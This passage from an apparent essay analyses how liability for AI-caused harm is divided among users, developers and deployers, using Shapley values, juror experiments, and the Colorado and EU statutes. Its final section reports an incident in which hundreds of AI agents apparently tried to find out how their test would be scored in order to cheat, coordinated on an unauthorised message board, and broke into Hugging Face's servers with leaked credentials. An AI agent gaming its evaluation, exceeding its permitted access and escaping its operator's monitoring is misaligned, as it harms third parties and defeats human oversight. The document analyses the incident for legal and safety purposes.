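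If the system can't bear its 16.7, there are at least five ways to proceed:

| Treatment of the system | User | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the other shares in proportion | 80 | 20 |
| Split its share equally | 75 | 25 |
| Deployer absorbs its share | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| System and deployer count as one party | 50 | 50 |
| Its fault is a fixed background fact | 100 | 0 |

The first three reallocate 16.7 points of the finished division, while the last two change the cooperative game from which the division is calculated. If the system and the deployer are treated as one party, that party bears half the harm, as did the single firm that was both developer and deployer. If the system's fault is treated as a fixed fact, like dry weather before a forest fire, the user's carelessness was enough by itself to cause the harm and the deployer's added nothing, so the user bears 100 percent and the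 deployer 0. Giving the system a weight of zero in the weighted Shapley value produces the same split, whatever weights the other two have.

The background treatment is the hardest to defend. It lets a careless deployer escape responsibility because its own product was also faulty. The but-for condition in the participants' training has the same effect. Rescaling raises the user's share from 66.7 to 80 even though the user's conduct is unchanged. That might be fair if the system had no connection to either of them, but the deployer chose it, configured it and profits from it.

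Absorption corresponds to the rule that employers answer for their employees. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 percent. Counting the system and its deployer as one party goes further, because it requires working out what would have happened if the deployer had done everything right.

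Absorption seems the best default where the deployer controls the system, since it leaves the user's share unchanged and needs no new counterfactuals. It is less convincing when a user has downloaded a model, modified it and run it without supervision. The system's fault may then belong with the user. The user would bear 83.3 if the system's share were added to their own, or 100 if the user and the system counted as one party.

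### How courts treat a party who cannot pay

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem, defendants who cannot pay. *Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint and Several Liability* (Brewer, 1985) compares three solutions using a car accident that causes $100,000 of damage. The victim is 30 percent at fault, defendant A is 10 percent at fault, and defendant B, who has no money, is 60 percent at fault.

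| Rule | A pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Reallocation by fault | $25,000 | $75,000 |

Under the last rule, the victim bears $45,000 of B's $60,000 and A pays the other $15,000, because the victim was three times as much at fault as A. Brewer prefers this rule because the other two put the entire missing amount on one side regardless of fault. The Minnesota Statutes (2007) require courts to reallocate uncollectible amounts this way, including to a victim who was at fault.

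When the victim is blameless, only the remaining defendants can share the loss. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California Court of Appeal case, a jury had awarded $1.5 million and assigned 10 percent of the fault to a hospital, 40 percent to a Dr Lurie and 50 percent to a Dr Schlossman. Schlossman then filed for bankruptcy. Lurie wanted to split Schlossman's $750,000 share equally with the hospital, which would have left the hospital owing $525,000 in total. The court instead divided it in proportion to their fault, so the hospital owed $300,000 and Lurie $1.2 million.

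The court described this as sharing the shortfall "as though the insolvent or absent person had originally not participated". In the data-loss game, the court's arithmetic doesn't match that description. If the system had not contributed, the user and the deployer would both have been necessary, and each would have a Shapley share of 50. Rescaling their shares with the court's arithmetic gives 80 and 20. If all three faults had been necessary, removing any one would have left no harm to divide. Rescaling is therefore a rule for sharing the shortfall, and it shouldn't be mistaken for a finding about what would have happened.

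Nguyen and colleagues chose proportional rescaling as their second reference because it is much more common than equal splitting in such cases. The comparison with insolvency is imperfect, though, because a bankrupt defendant is still legally at fault, while an AI system has no percentage of fault to begin with. The New Jersey Supreme Court has held that a jury must still assign a percentage to a party whose debts a bankruptcy court has discharged. ALEC, an organisation that drafts model laws for state legislators, defends counting absent parties in its *Comparative Fault Act* because the named parties could otherwise get "artificially high percentages of responsibility".

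Parties who are immune from lawsuits are a closer match to an AI system that cannot be made to pay. Under the Utah Code's *Separate special verdicts on total damages and proportion of fault* (2008), the jury first assigns them a share of the fault. If their combined share is below 40 percent, the judge sets it to zero and rescales the other parties' shares. If it is 40 percent or more, it stays, and the victim does not recover that part of the damages. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000 and there is one defendant. If an immune party has 39 percent of the fault, the defendant owes the full $100,000, but at 40 percent the defendant owes $60,000.

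### Thresholds

Many American rules on the victim's own fault have such a jump. Under contributory negligence, a victim who was even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. Under pure comparative negligence, a victim who was 30 percent at fault recovers 70 percent of the damages. Modified comparative negligence works the same way up to a limit, beyond which the victim gets nothing.

According to *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (updated June 2026), four states and the District of Columbia keep contributory negligence, and ten states generally use the pure comparative rule. Another ten bar recovery by victims who are 50 percent or more at fault, and 25 bar recovery by those who are more than 50 percent at fault. Louisiana joined the last group in January 2026, and New York adopted a similar bar in May for some road-accident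 claims. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the objection to such limits a "knife-edge problem".

Removing an AI system from the list of responsible parties can raise the victim's share enough to bar recovery. Suppose a juror first assigns 45 percent to the victim, 25 to the deployer, 15 to the user and 15 to the system. If the deployer absorbs the system's share, the victim stays at 45 percent and can recover $55,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the juror instead rescales the remaining shares to total 100 percent, the victim has 52.9 percent and typically gets nothing. For immune parties, the Utah Code's *Comparative negligence* avoids this by applying the bar before any reallocation.

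The third phase of the experiment tested whether jurors would shift their percentages to avoid such results. A third of the participants learned only rules without a jump. Each of the others learned one rule with a jump, and a calculator on the screen showed what their percentages meant in dollars.

| Rule | Outcome that favours the victim | Records starting just on the wrong side | Estimated rise in that outcome, in points |
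|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Deployer at 1% or more | 88% | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Contributory negligence | Victim at 0% | 23% | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Bar at 50% | Victim at 49% or less | 40% | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | Deployer at 51% or more | 58% | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

Very few jurors crossed a threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 records (3.9 percent) when the rules had a jump, and crossed the same threshold in 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) when the rules had none. Nine of the 10 crossings under rules with a jump favoured the victim. None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, but combined they showed a rise of 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

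Participants explained seven threshold crossings, including two from records that had failed the reading check, and none cited the rule. P085 raised the deployer's share for the leaked manuscript from 10 to exactly 51 percent, which increased what the victim could demand from the deployer from $10,000 to $95,000. In explaining the change, P085 assumed that the company had assured the editor the data would be safe, which was not in the case. P076 lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. P092 came closest to mentioning money, saying the deployer should be "fined at a higher rate".

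The result for joint and several liability is weaker than it looks. That rule helps a victim when one defendant can't pay, but the cases gave no information about anybody's wealth, and the calculator computed the total as if both defendants could pay. Raising the deployer's share from 0 to 1 percent therefore didn't increase the total on the screen. Participants had also committed to their percentages twice before they learned the rule.

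Studies of other accidents suggest that thresholds matter more. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) examined nearly 1,000 real lawsuits. Juries in states with a cutoff were much less likely to assign the victim more than 50 percent of the fault, and more likely to assign exactly 50 percent or slightly less. The cutoff may also affect which cases people bring, so this comparison can't prove that it changed how juries assigned fault.

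*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) describes an experiment closer to a trial. In it, 489 students watched a four-hour video about a teenager with severe brain injuries, then deliberated in 84 juries. Juries that knew about a 51 percent bar assigned more fault to the defendants and awarded damages more often, but the awards were smaller, so the overall cost to defendants hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues used one-paragraph cases with damages fixed at $100,000 and no deliberation. Their participants had less reason to skew the percentages and could not adjust the award instead.

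Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. The victim could then collect from the deployer even if blame had moved to a user with no money. Their evidence on invented fault is thin, for the reasons above. They also acknowledge that the rule would not help in the 23 records where blame moved only to the victim.

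### The responsibility gap

The jurors' difficulty resembles what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for what they could control or foresee. A system that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict, so they don't seem responsible for the result. The system doesn't understand what it does, so it isn't responsible either. Some harms would then be nobody's fault, even though they look like wrongs rather than accidents of nature.

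One reply is to spread responsibility more widely. The philosopher Hyungrae Noh, whose paper BetaNews covered in *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, argues that developers, users and in some cases AI systems share a duty to deal with such harms, even unforeseen ones. This may help to get errors corrected quickly, but it doesn't help to decide how much each party should pay. Any share given to the AI system has to be reassigned to someone else before the victim can collect it, as in the second phase of the experiment.

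A stronger reply is that the harms may be foreseeable after all. The makers of an AI agent may be unable to predict which file it will delete, but they can predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong one. Releasing it without a confirmation step can then be careless in the ordinary sense. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a company could take every reasonable precaution and still release a system that does harm in a wholly new way.

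For those remaining cases, the law can separate payment from blame. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes. Under strict product liability, which the EU is extending to AI, even a careful manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among their customers. These rules settle who compensates the victim, but they won't fully satisfy someone who thinks a wrong requires a wrongdoer.

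Companies have tried to use the gap as a defence. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that did not exist, was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, but recommended ruling the defence out in advance because companies would otherwise have less reason to be careful.

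Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". A deployer therefore can't blame the system alone, but it can argue that the user or the victim bears a larger share of the fault.

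## Statutes that divide fault between AI developers and deployers

California's statute contains no method for dividing responsibility for a harm among those involved. Colorado and the European Union have chosen nearly opposite methods. Colorado courts will compare how much the developer and the deployer were each at fault, while in the EU the liable companies will be jointly and severally liable to the victim.

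### Relative fault in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The new law is narrower and starts on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets the rule on fault for lawsuits brought under the state's anti-discrimination laws over decisions that an automated system "materially influenced". The decision must concern education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Material influence means that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by ranking job applicants. A deployer is any business, such as an employer, that uses one of these systems, so the term covers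 companies that would elsewhere be called users. A developer makes or sells the system, makes a component meant for it, or deliberately turns another system into one of this kind.

In such a suit, the court must allocate fault among deployers and developers "based on their relative fault for the violation". A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. If a developer sells a tool only for sorting repair requests and a landlord uses it to reject tenants, the developer is not liable under this section.

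The Colorado General Assembly did not define relative fault. Suppose a hiring tool ranks women lower because its developer trained it carelessly, and an employer skips the human review that would have caught the problem. Both failures were necessary for the harm, so each company has a Shapley share of 50 percent. A judge who thinks the employer ignored clear warnings might instead assign 70 percent to the employer and 30 percent to the developer. The statute's wording allows either approach. It may be unclear what fault a court should compare in discrimination claims about a neutral-looking practice that has unequal effects, where nobody intended to discriminate.

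Other gaps concern who pays. The section's heading includes "no joint and several liability", but under its text the section creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Existing law therefore decides whether a victim can collect one company's share from the other. Unlike Minnesota law, the section has no rule for reallocating the share of a company that cannot pay. It also provides no share for parties who are neither developers nor deployers, such as a supplier of biased data. Health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except for employment decisions. The exemption covers the definitions of "developer" and "deployer", but not the fault rule that uses those words.

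The state attorney general may write rules about what counts as material influence, and an interim draft of October 6, 2026 contains a presumption about it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption. A broad presumption could bring more decisions, and so more developers, under the fault rule.

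### Liability for the whole harm in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that first reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by December 9. It imposes strict liability: a company is liable if its product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, or than the law required, and this caused death, injury, or damage to property or data that the victim did not use purely for work. (Professional use excludes data more readily than property: any professional use of the data is enough.)

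Discrimination by itself does not trigger liability under the directive, according to the introductory paragraphs of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), so the EU and Colorado rules cover different harms. A separate EU proposal would have adapted liability rules outside product law to AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

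Software is a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Component makers are liable too. If a developer supplies an AI model to a company that builds it into a home robot, and a defect in the model makes the robot dangerous, an injured owner can claim the full damages from either the robot maker or the developer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions.

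A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or makes the product more dangerous. The modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not change. This may be hard to prove for a company that has further trained somebody else's AI model, because the extra training can affect how the whole model behaves. If the original manufacturer still controls the software and its updates, it remains liable for defects that appear later, including through machine learning.

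The directive's list of liable companies doesn't include a business that only uses an AI system. That business's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and neither does the act of a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the manufacturer's liability.

A company that has paid the victim can seek repayment from the other liable companies (recourse). The European Parliament and Council left the method of dividing the loss to national law, so a court could use degrees of fault or a Shapley value. If the model was the robot's only defect, the robot maker added nothing to the harm and its Shapley share is zero. Under a purely causal division, the robot maker could recover everything from the developer.

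Small software companies are an exception. If the developer was one when it put the model on the market, the robot maker can agree by contract to give up recourse. The robot maker then bears the whole loss even though its causal share is zero. The victim can still claim from either company.

### One harm and a bankrupt deployer

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how the two laws compare. In Colorado, a hiring tool leads an employer to discriminate against an applicant. In the EU, a robot with a defective AI model injures its owner. Each victim loses 100. In both cases, a court would assign 40 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 60 percent to the deployer, which here means the employer or the robot maker. The deployer is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

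| Situation | Developer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, each company liable for its own share | 40 | 60 |
| Colorado, if existing law allows joint and several liability | 100 | 0 |
| Colorado, if the developer had not provided for this use | 0 | 100 |
| EU, both companies liable | 100 | 0 |

The EU developer has a recourse claim for 60 against the deployer. If the bankrupt deployer can pay a tenth of its debts, the developer gets 6 back and bears 94. In Colorado, if each company is liable only for its own share, the victim has the claim for 60 instead, gets 6 and bears 54.

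Before selling to a customer, a developer can usually check its finances or require it to buy insurance, while a job applicant or a robot's owner can do little about the risk that a company will go bankrupt. This is a good argument for the EU rule, but it is weaker when a developer has thousands of small customers or played only a slight part in the harm. If both companies are bankrupt, the victim gets nothing from them under either law. EU countries may then use a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't rely on public money.

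The laws also differ on misuse. A Colorado developer is not liable under the fault rule for a use it did not provide for. An EU court considers every reasonably foreseeable use of a product, including some misuse, so a developer can't escape liability there just because its documents never mentioned the customer's use.

### When sharing a harm makes companies less careful

The earlier example of a precaution costing 60 showed that shares that add up to the harm can give each party too little reason to prevent it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), in which team members share what they produce. Each member does all of their own extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so they all work too little.

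In an invented example, a developer and a deployer can each run safety checks to reduce the same expected harm, which is 100 without any checks. Each check reduces it by 8. A company's first five checks cost 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, respectively. Society benefits from every check that costs less than 8, so each company should run four. But if each company pays for half of the harm, a check saves it only 4, so it runs only two.

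| Part of the harm charged to each company | Checks run | Harm | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2 and 2 | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| 75% and 25% | 3 and 1 | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| 100% and 0% | 4 and 0 | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| 100% and 100% | 4 and 4 | 36 | 32 | 68 |

Charging each company for the whole harm produces the right number of checks, but the companies then pay 72 for a harm of 36.

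A more complicated formula would not solve the problem if the payments always add up to the harm and depend only on its size. Suppose both companies run four checks. If one secretly drops its fourth, it saves 7 and the harm rises by 8. Since the court can't see who dropped the check, it must raise each company's payment by at least 7 to deter both. Those increases total at least 14, but the harm has risen by only 8. Holmström proved the general result for teams whose members can vary their effort smoothly and unobserved.

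His remedy was to let the total payments differ from the total harm. In the example, each company could pay the whole harm minus a fixed 18. When both run four checks, they pay 18 each, which exactly covers the harm of 36. If one drops a check, the harm is 44 and each pays 26, so skipping the check no longer saves money. The payments then add up to 52, and the extra 8 has to go to someone outside the group, for example to the state as a fine.

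### When the court can see who was careless

Lando and Schweizer (2021) found in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that dividing liability by the Shapley value or the NESS test can give companies the right incentives. They assume that the court knows what each company did and what it should have done. Under the negligence rule they study, a company that took due care pays nothing, and careless companies pay for the harm beyond what would have happened if everyone had been careful.

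In the example, due care means each company runs four checks. A company that drops one now has to pay for the extra 8 in harm by itself, more than the 7 it saves. If each company runs only two checks, the avoidable harm is 32 and each company's Shapley share is 16. Running its two missing checks would cost a company only 12, so both have reason to run them. The victim bears the 36 in harm that remains when everyone takes due care.

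Lando and Schweizer mainly asked whether the but-for test makes people careful. In their example, two firms can pollute a river. One polluter would kill 70 fish and two would kill 100. Each fish is worth 1, and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49. Both should avoid it, because that would cost 98 in total and prevent a loss of 100. But if both pollute, the but-for test makes each liable only for the 30 extra deaths it caused. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so neither has reason to stop, and the owner of the fish bears the remaining loss of 40.

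It is also stable for both firms to be careful, as Steven Shavell showed in 1980. A firm that expects the other to be careful would owe 70 for polluting, so it is careful too. The but-for test therefore works if each firm expects the other to take care, but the firms save money if both pollute.

The Shapley value removes the bad outcome. A polluter adds 70 deaths if it joins first and 30 if it joins second. The average is 50, so each owes 50 when both pollute, and spending 49 on prevention is cheaper than paying that. The NESS test also works, because it counts both firms as causes of deaths that either could have caused alone, so the owner can recover the full 100.

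These results follow from what Lando and Schweizer call the compensation principle. Both firms keep polluting only if neither owes more than the 49 that stopping would cost it, so together they can owe at most 98. If they must pay for all 100 dead fish, at least one does better by stopping. The other then faces a bill of 70 and stops too. Lando and Schweizer prove the principle for any number of parties, including cases where the victim can also take precautions.

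This argument for the Shapley value is weaker than it first seems, because any division works if careful companies pay nothing and careless ones together cover the avoidable harm. Dividing the loss in proportion to pollution would also work. The but-for test is sufficient when careless acts make each other worse. In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of a pollutant but emit 15 and 25, and the harm is the square of the total. The harm is therefore 1,600, compared with 400 if both had obeyed the limit. Under the but-for test the firms owe 375 and 975, which more than covers the extra 1,200. Their Shapley shares are 300 and 900, which cover it exactly.

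Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value partly for its fairness principles and partly because of cases where one mistake cancels another. In one, a doctor prescribes a wrong drug that would kill the patient, a loss of 10. A nurse carelessly fails to give it, and the untreated patient suffers a loss of 1. The doctor's Shapley share is 5 and the nurse's is −4, because the nurse's mistake prevented a much greater harm. Since the nurse can't owe a negative amount and the actual loss is only 1, Lando and Schweizer would make the doctor pay 1 and the nurse nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays 1 and the doctor pays nothing, although the doctor's mistake was far more dangerous.

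Holmström assumes that team members' effort is hidden and that their shares always add up to the whole. Lando and Schweizer's model differs mainly in that the court can see who was careless, and it also leaves the victim to bear any harm that remains when everybody is careful. Both assumptions matter for AI. If nobody agrees how much testing a model needed, a court can't reliably tell the careful company from the careless one, and the division starts to resemble a fixed percentage. Colorado's requirement that developers and deployers keep relevant records for at least three years may help, but a court would still have to decide what the standard should have been.

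EU companies are liable even if they were careful, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. If national courts divided recourse by fixed percentages, the companies would face the same weak incentives as in the example with two checks each. If recourse depends on who skipped a check, the careless company can expect to pay more, which can restore the incentive to check even though the shares still add up to the harm.

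Lando and Schweizer also assume that the parties act at the same time, but an AI developer usually releases a model before the deployer decides how to use it. What counts as due care for the deployer may depend on what the developer did. Lando and Schweizer also do not study how much of a risky activity companies undertake. Under their rule, a careful company pays nothing however widely it sells its system, so it may sell too much.

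Their model also leaves out bankruptcy. A deployer that expects to go bankrupt has no financial reason to run any checks. In the safety-check example, a developer that expects to pay for half the harm runs two checks, for a total cost of 88, while one that expects to pay for all of it runs four, which lowers the total to 84. Joint and several liability therefore keeps at least one company careful, but it cannot replace the deployer's missing checks. Li, Faure and Havu argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022) that liability should give the people and companies involved with AI reason to reduce accidents efficiently, because the systems do not yet operate fully autonomously.

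### What contracts can change

A developer and a deployer can often undo the law's division of liability between them by adjusting the price of a licence. Suppose the developer needs to earn 200 from each licence, and each licence brings an expected liability of 40. If the developer is liable, it charges 240. If the deployer is liable, it pays 200 for the licence and expects to pay another 40 in damages. Either way, the deployer spends 240 on average and the developer keeps 200. The companies can also transfer liability with an indemnity, in which one promises to cover what the other has to pay.

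Contracts can overcome the problem Holmström identified. With equal shares and two checks each, the two companies in the earlier example spend 76 in total on checks and damages. If they agree to run four each, and can inspect each other's work, they spend 68 and can split the 8 they save. This helps only if the companies together have to pay for the whole harm. Otherwise they may save money at the victim's expense. For instance, if each company is liable only for its own share, a developer could leave the riskiest work to a deployer with almost no assets.

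Joint and several liability makes it harder for a developer to shift liability to a deployer, because the victim can still collect from the developer. Under the directive, companies also cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. They can still agree on how to divide the compensation among themselves, within the limits of national law.

Colorado's act voids terms in contracts between AI developers and deployers that protect either company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A contract can still indemnify the developer if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not provided for and the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires. Holland & Knight advised companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

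The developer can still raise its price, which, unlike an indemnity, preserves its incentive to reduce harm. Suppose an extra test costs the developer 5 and reduces its expected liability from 40 to 30. A developer that charges more but remains liable will run the test, because it spends 5 to save 10. If the deployer indemnifies the developer, the deployer gets the saving and the developer still pays for the test, so the developer has no reason to run it unless the contract requires it. Colorado's ban therefore lets companies shift the expected cost while leaving each with a reason to be careful. They may also buy insurance, which preserves that reason only if careful companies pay lower premiums.

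Prices will not offset the law's division if one side doesn't understand the risk. A small business that accepts a supplier's standard terms may not realise that it has taken on an expected liability of 40, so it won't ask for a discount. Parties also can't negotiate if they don't know each other. A developer that lets anyone download its model may never learn who uses it, and the people whom an automated system rejects or injures usually had no say in the contract between the companies.

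## Hundreds of AI agents in one attack: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The rules in Colorado and the EU divide liability among a short list of companies. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and set their tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. A Shapley division can make such a company responsible for nearly all of the harm or almost none, depending on whether one counts the agents as 700 parties, as one or as none.

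### What happened

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board it had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

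The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as set. The test's creators estimate that the intended flaw offers no way into 30 to 40 percent of the programs. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next morning the same agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others soon joined in. At the height of the attack, over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

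According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests, repaired the affected system and resumed the tests on July 7.

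The independent evidence covers the agents much better than it covers OpenAI. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have missed things or judged the agents too leniently. Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI and from allegations not yet tested in court.

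### The candidates, and the state's choice

OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible, since it ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred". It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A value function needs this kind of evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had been more careful. The estimate doesn't prove that an alert would have prevented the break-in, since the one on June 27 did not stop the earlier test.

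Several others had some part in the events. ExploitGym, a published test, included many impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. JFrog, a software company, made the package service in which the agents set up the board, and the agents exploited flaws in that service. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open to anyone, and the agents used it as a base. Some Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws that nobody had discovered.

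All of these parties could have a share of the responsibility if we compare what happened with what would have happened had each party been absent. Far fewer would have a share if the comparison is with each party acting without fault, because an undiscovered flaw does not by itself show carelessness. Exposing credentials is more plausibly careless. Hugging Face was the victim, and in many legal systems any fault on its part would reduce the damages it could recover.

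California blames a single party, OpenAI, for the break-in. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, names as defendants OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for people or companies the state has not yet identified. The state refers to them collectively as "OpenAI" and accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

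The complaint also cites OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, and the state treats this as evidence of serious gaps in the company's monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company knew by July 17 that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, but its own alert on July 19 led it to connect its agents with the attack the next day.

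An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other labs' practices may help a court decide which precautions were reasonable, but they don't change how much OpenAI contributed to this attack.

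California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. It isn't asking for compensation for Hugging Face, so the court may never have to divide responsibility for the harm. If Hugging Face sued, however, someone might have to decide whether the agents count among the parties that can share responsibility.

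### One operator and many agents

A simple model illustrates how much depends on that decision, though it is not a finding about the break-in. Suppose that a harm of 100 occurs only if the operator (the company that runs the agents) is careless and at least k of its n interchangeable agents take part.

To find the operator's Shapley share, line up all n + 1 parties at random. The operator is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places. It adds the 100 if at least k agents are ahead of it, which means that it has to be in one of the places from k + 1 to n + 1. There are n − k + 1 of these, so:

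operator's Shapley share = (n − k + 1) / (n + 1)

The agents divide the remaining k/(n + 1) equally. With two agents, either of which is enough, the operator's share is two thirds, the same as the share of the user whose misuse required only one of two companies to be careless. With 700 agents, the operator's share is 700/701 if one agent is enough and 1/701 if all of them are needed.

| Agents needed, out of 700 | Operator's Shapley share | All agents' Shapley shares together | Operator's Banzhaf index |
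|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| 300 | 57.2 | 42.8 | 99.99 |
| 351 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| 400 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 0.01 |
| 700 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The Banzhaf index changes so abruptly because nearly all possible groups of agents have close to 350 members. Almost every group is large enough if the attack needs 300 agents, but almost none is if it needs 400. Under the Shapley value, every number of agents ahead of the operator is equally likely, so the operator's share falls steadily as the number of agents needed rises.

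The operator's conduct and its counterfactual contribution of 100 are the same in every row. In the last row, each agent is as necessary as the operator, so the symmetry principle gives all 701 parties equal shares. A court would find it hard to accept that a company that started all 700 agents owes only 1/701 of the damage.

Nobody has established a value of k for the real attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of steps into Hugging Face to one copy of the internal model, which suggests that a small group might have been enough. But OpenAI also thinks the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any of them could have alone. The harm also grew as the agents reached more servers, so it was not all-or-nothing.

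The agents were also not interchangeable. One agent found the credentials and later the first way into the servers. Another was the first to run its own commands there, and went on to coordinate the attack. Suppose the attack required the operator, one of these specialists in particular, and at least one of the other 699 agents. Because that specialist could not be replaced, the operator's share falls from 99.9 to just under 50, and the specialist has an equal share.

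It is hard to tell whether any agent was irreplaceable. The agent that started the main message board, PHASEONE10841, was probably replaceable, because other agents had been using a different board for about five hours. Other agents also quickly reproduced the first way into Hugging Face, but they had already seen how it worked, so it is much harder to tell whether one of them would have discovered it independently.

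### Splitting and merging

The number of agents is fixed in the model, but in practice the operator chooses it and can run a few agents for a long time or many for a short time. Even after the event, the count can be unclear. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, which carried on the work. One could count them as two parties, or as one party that continued under another name.

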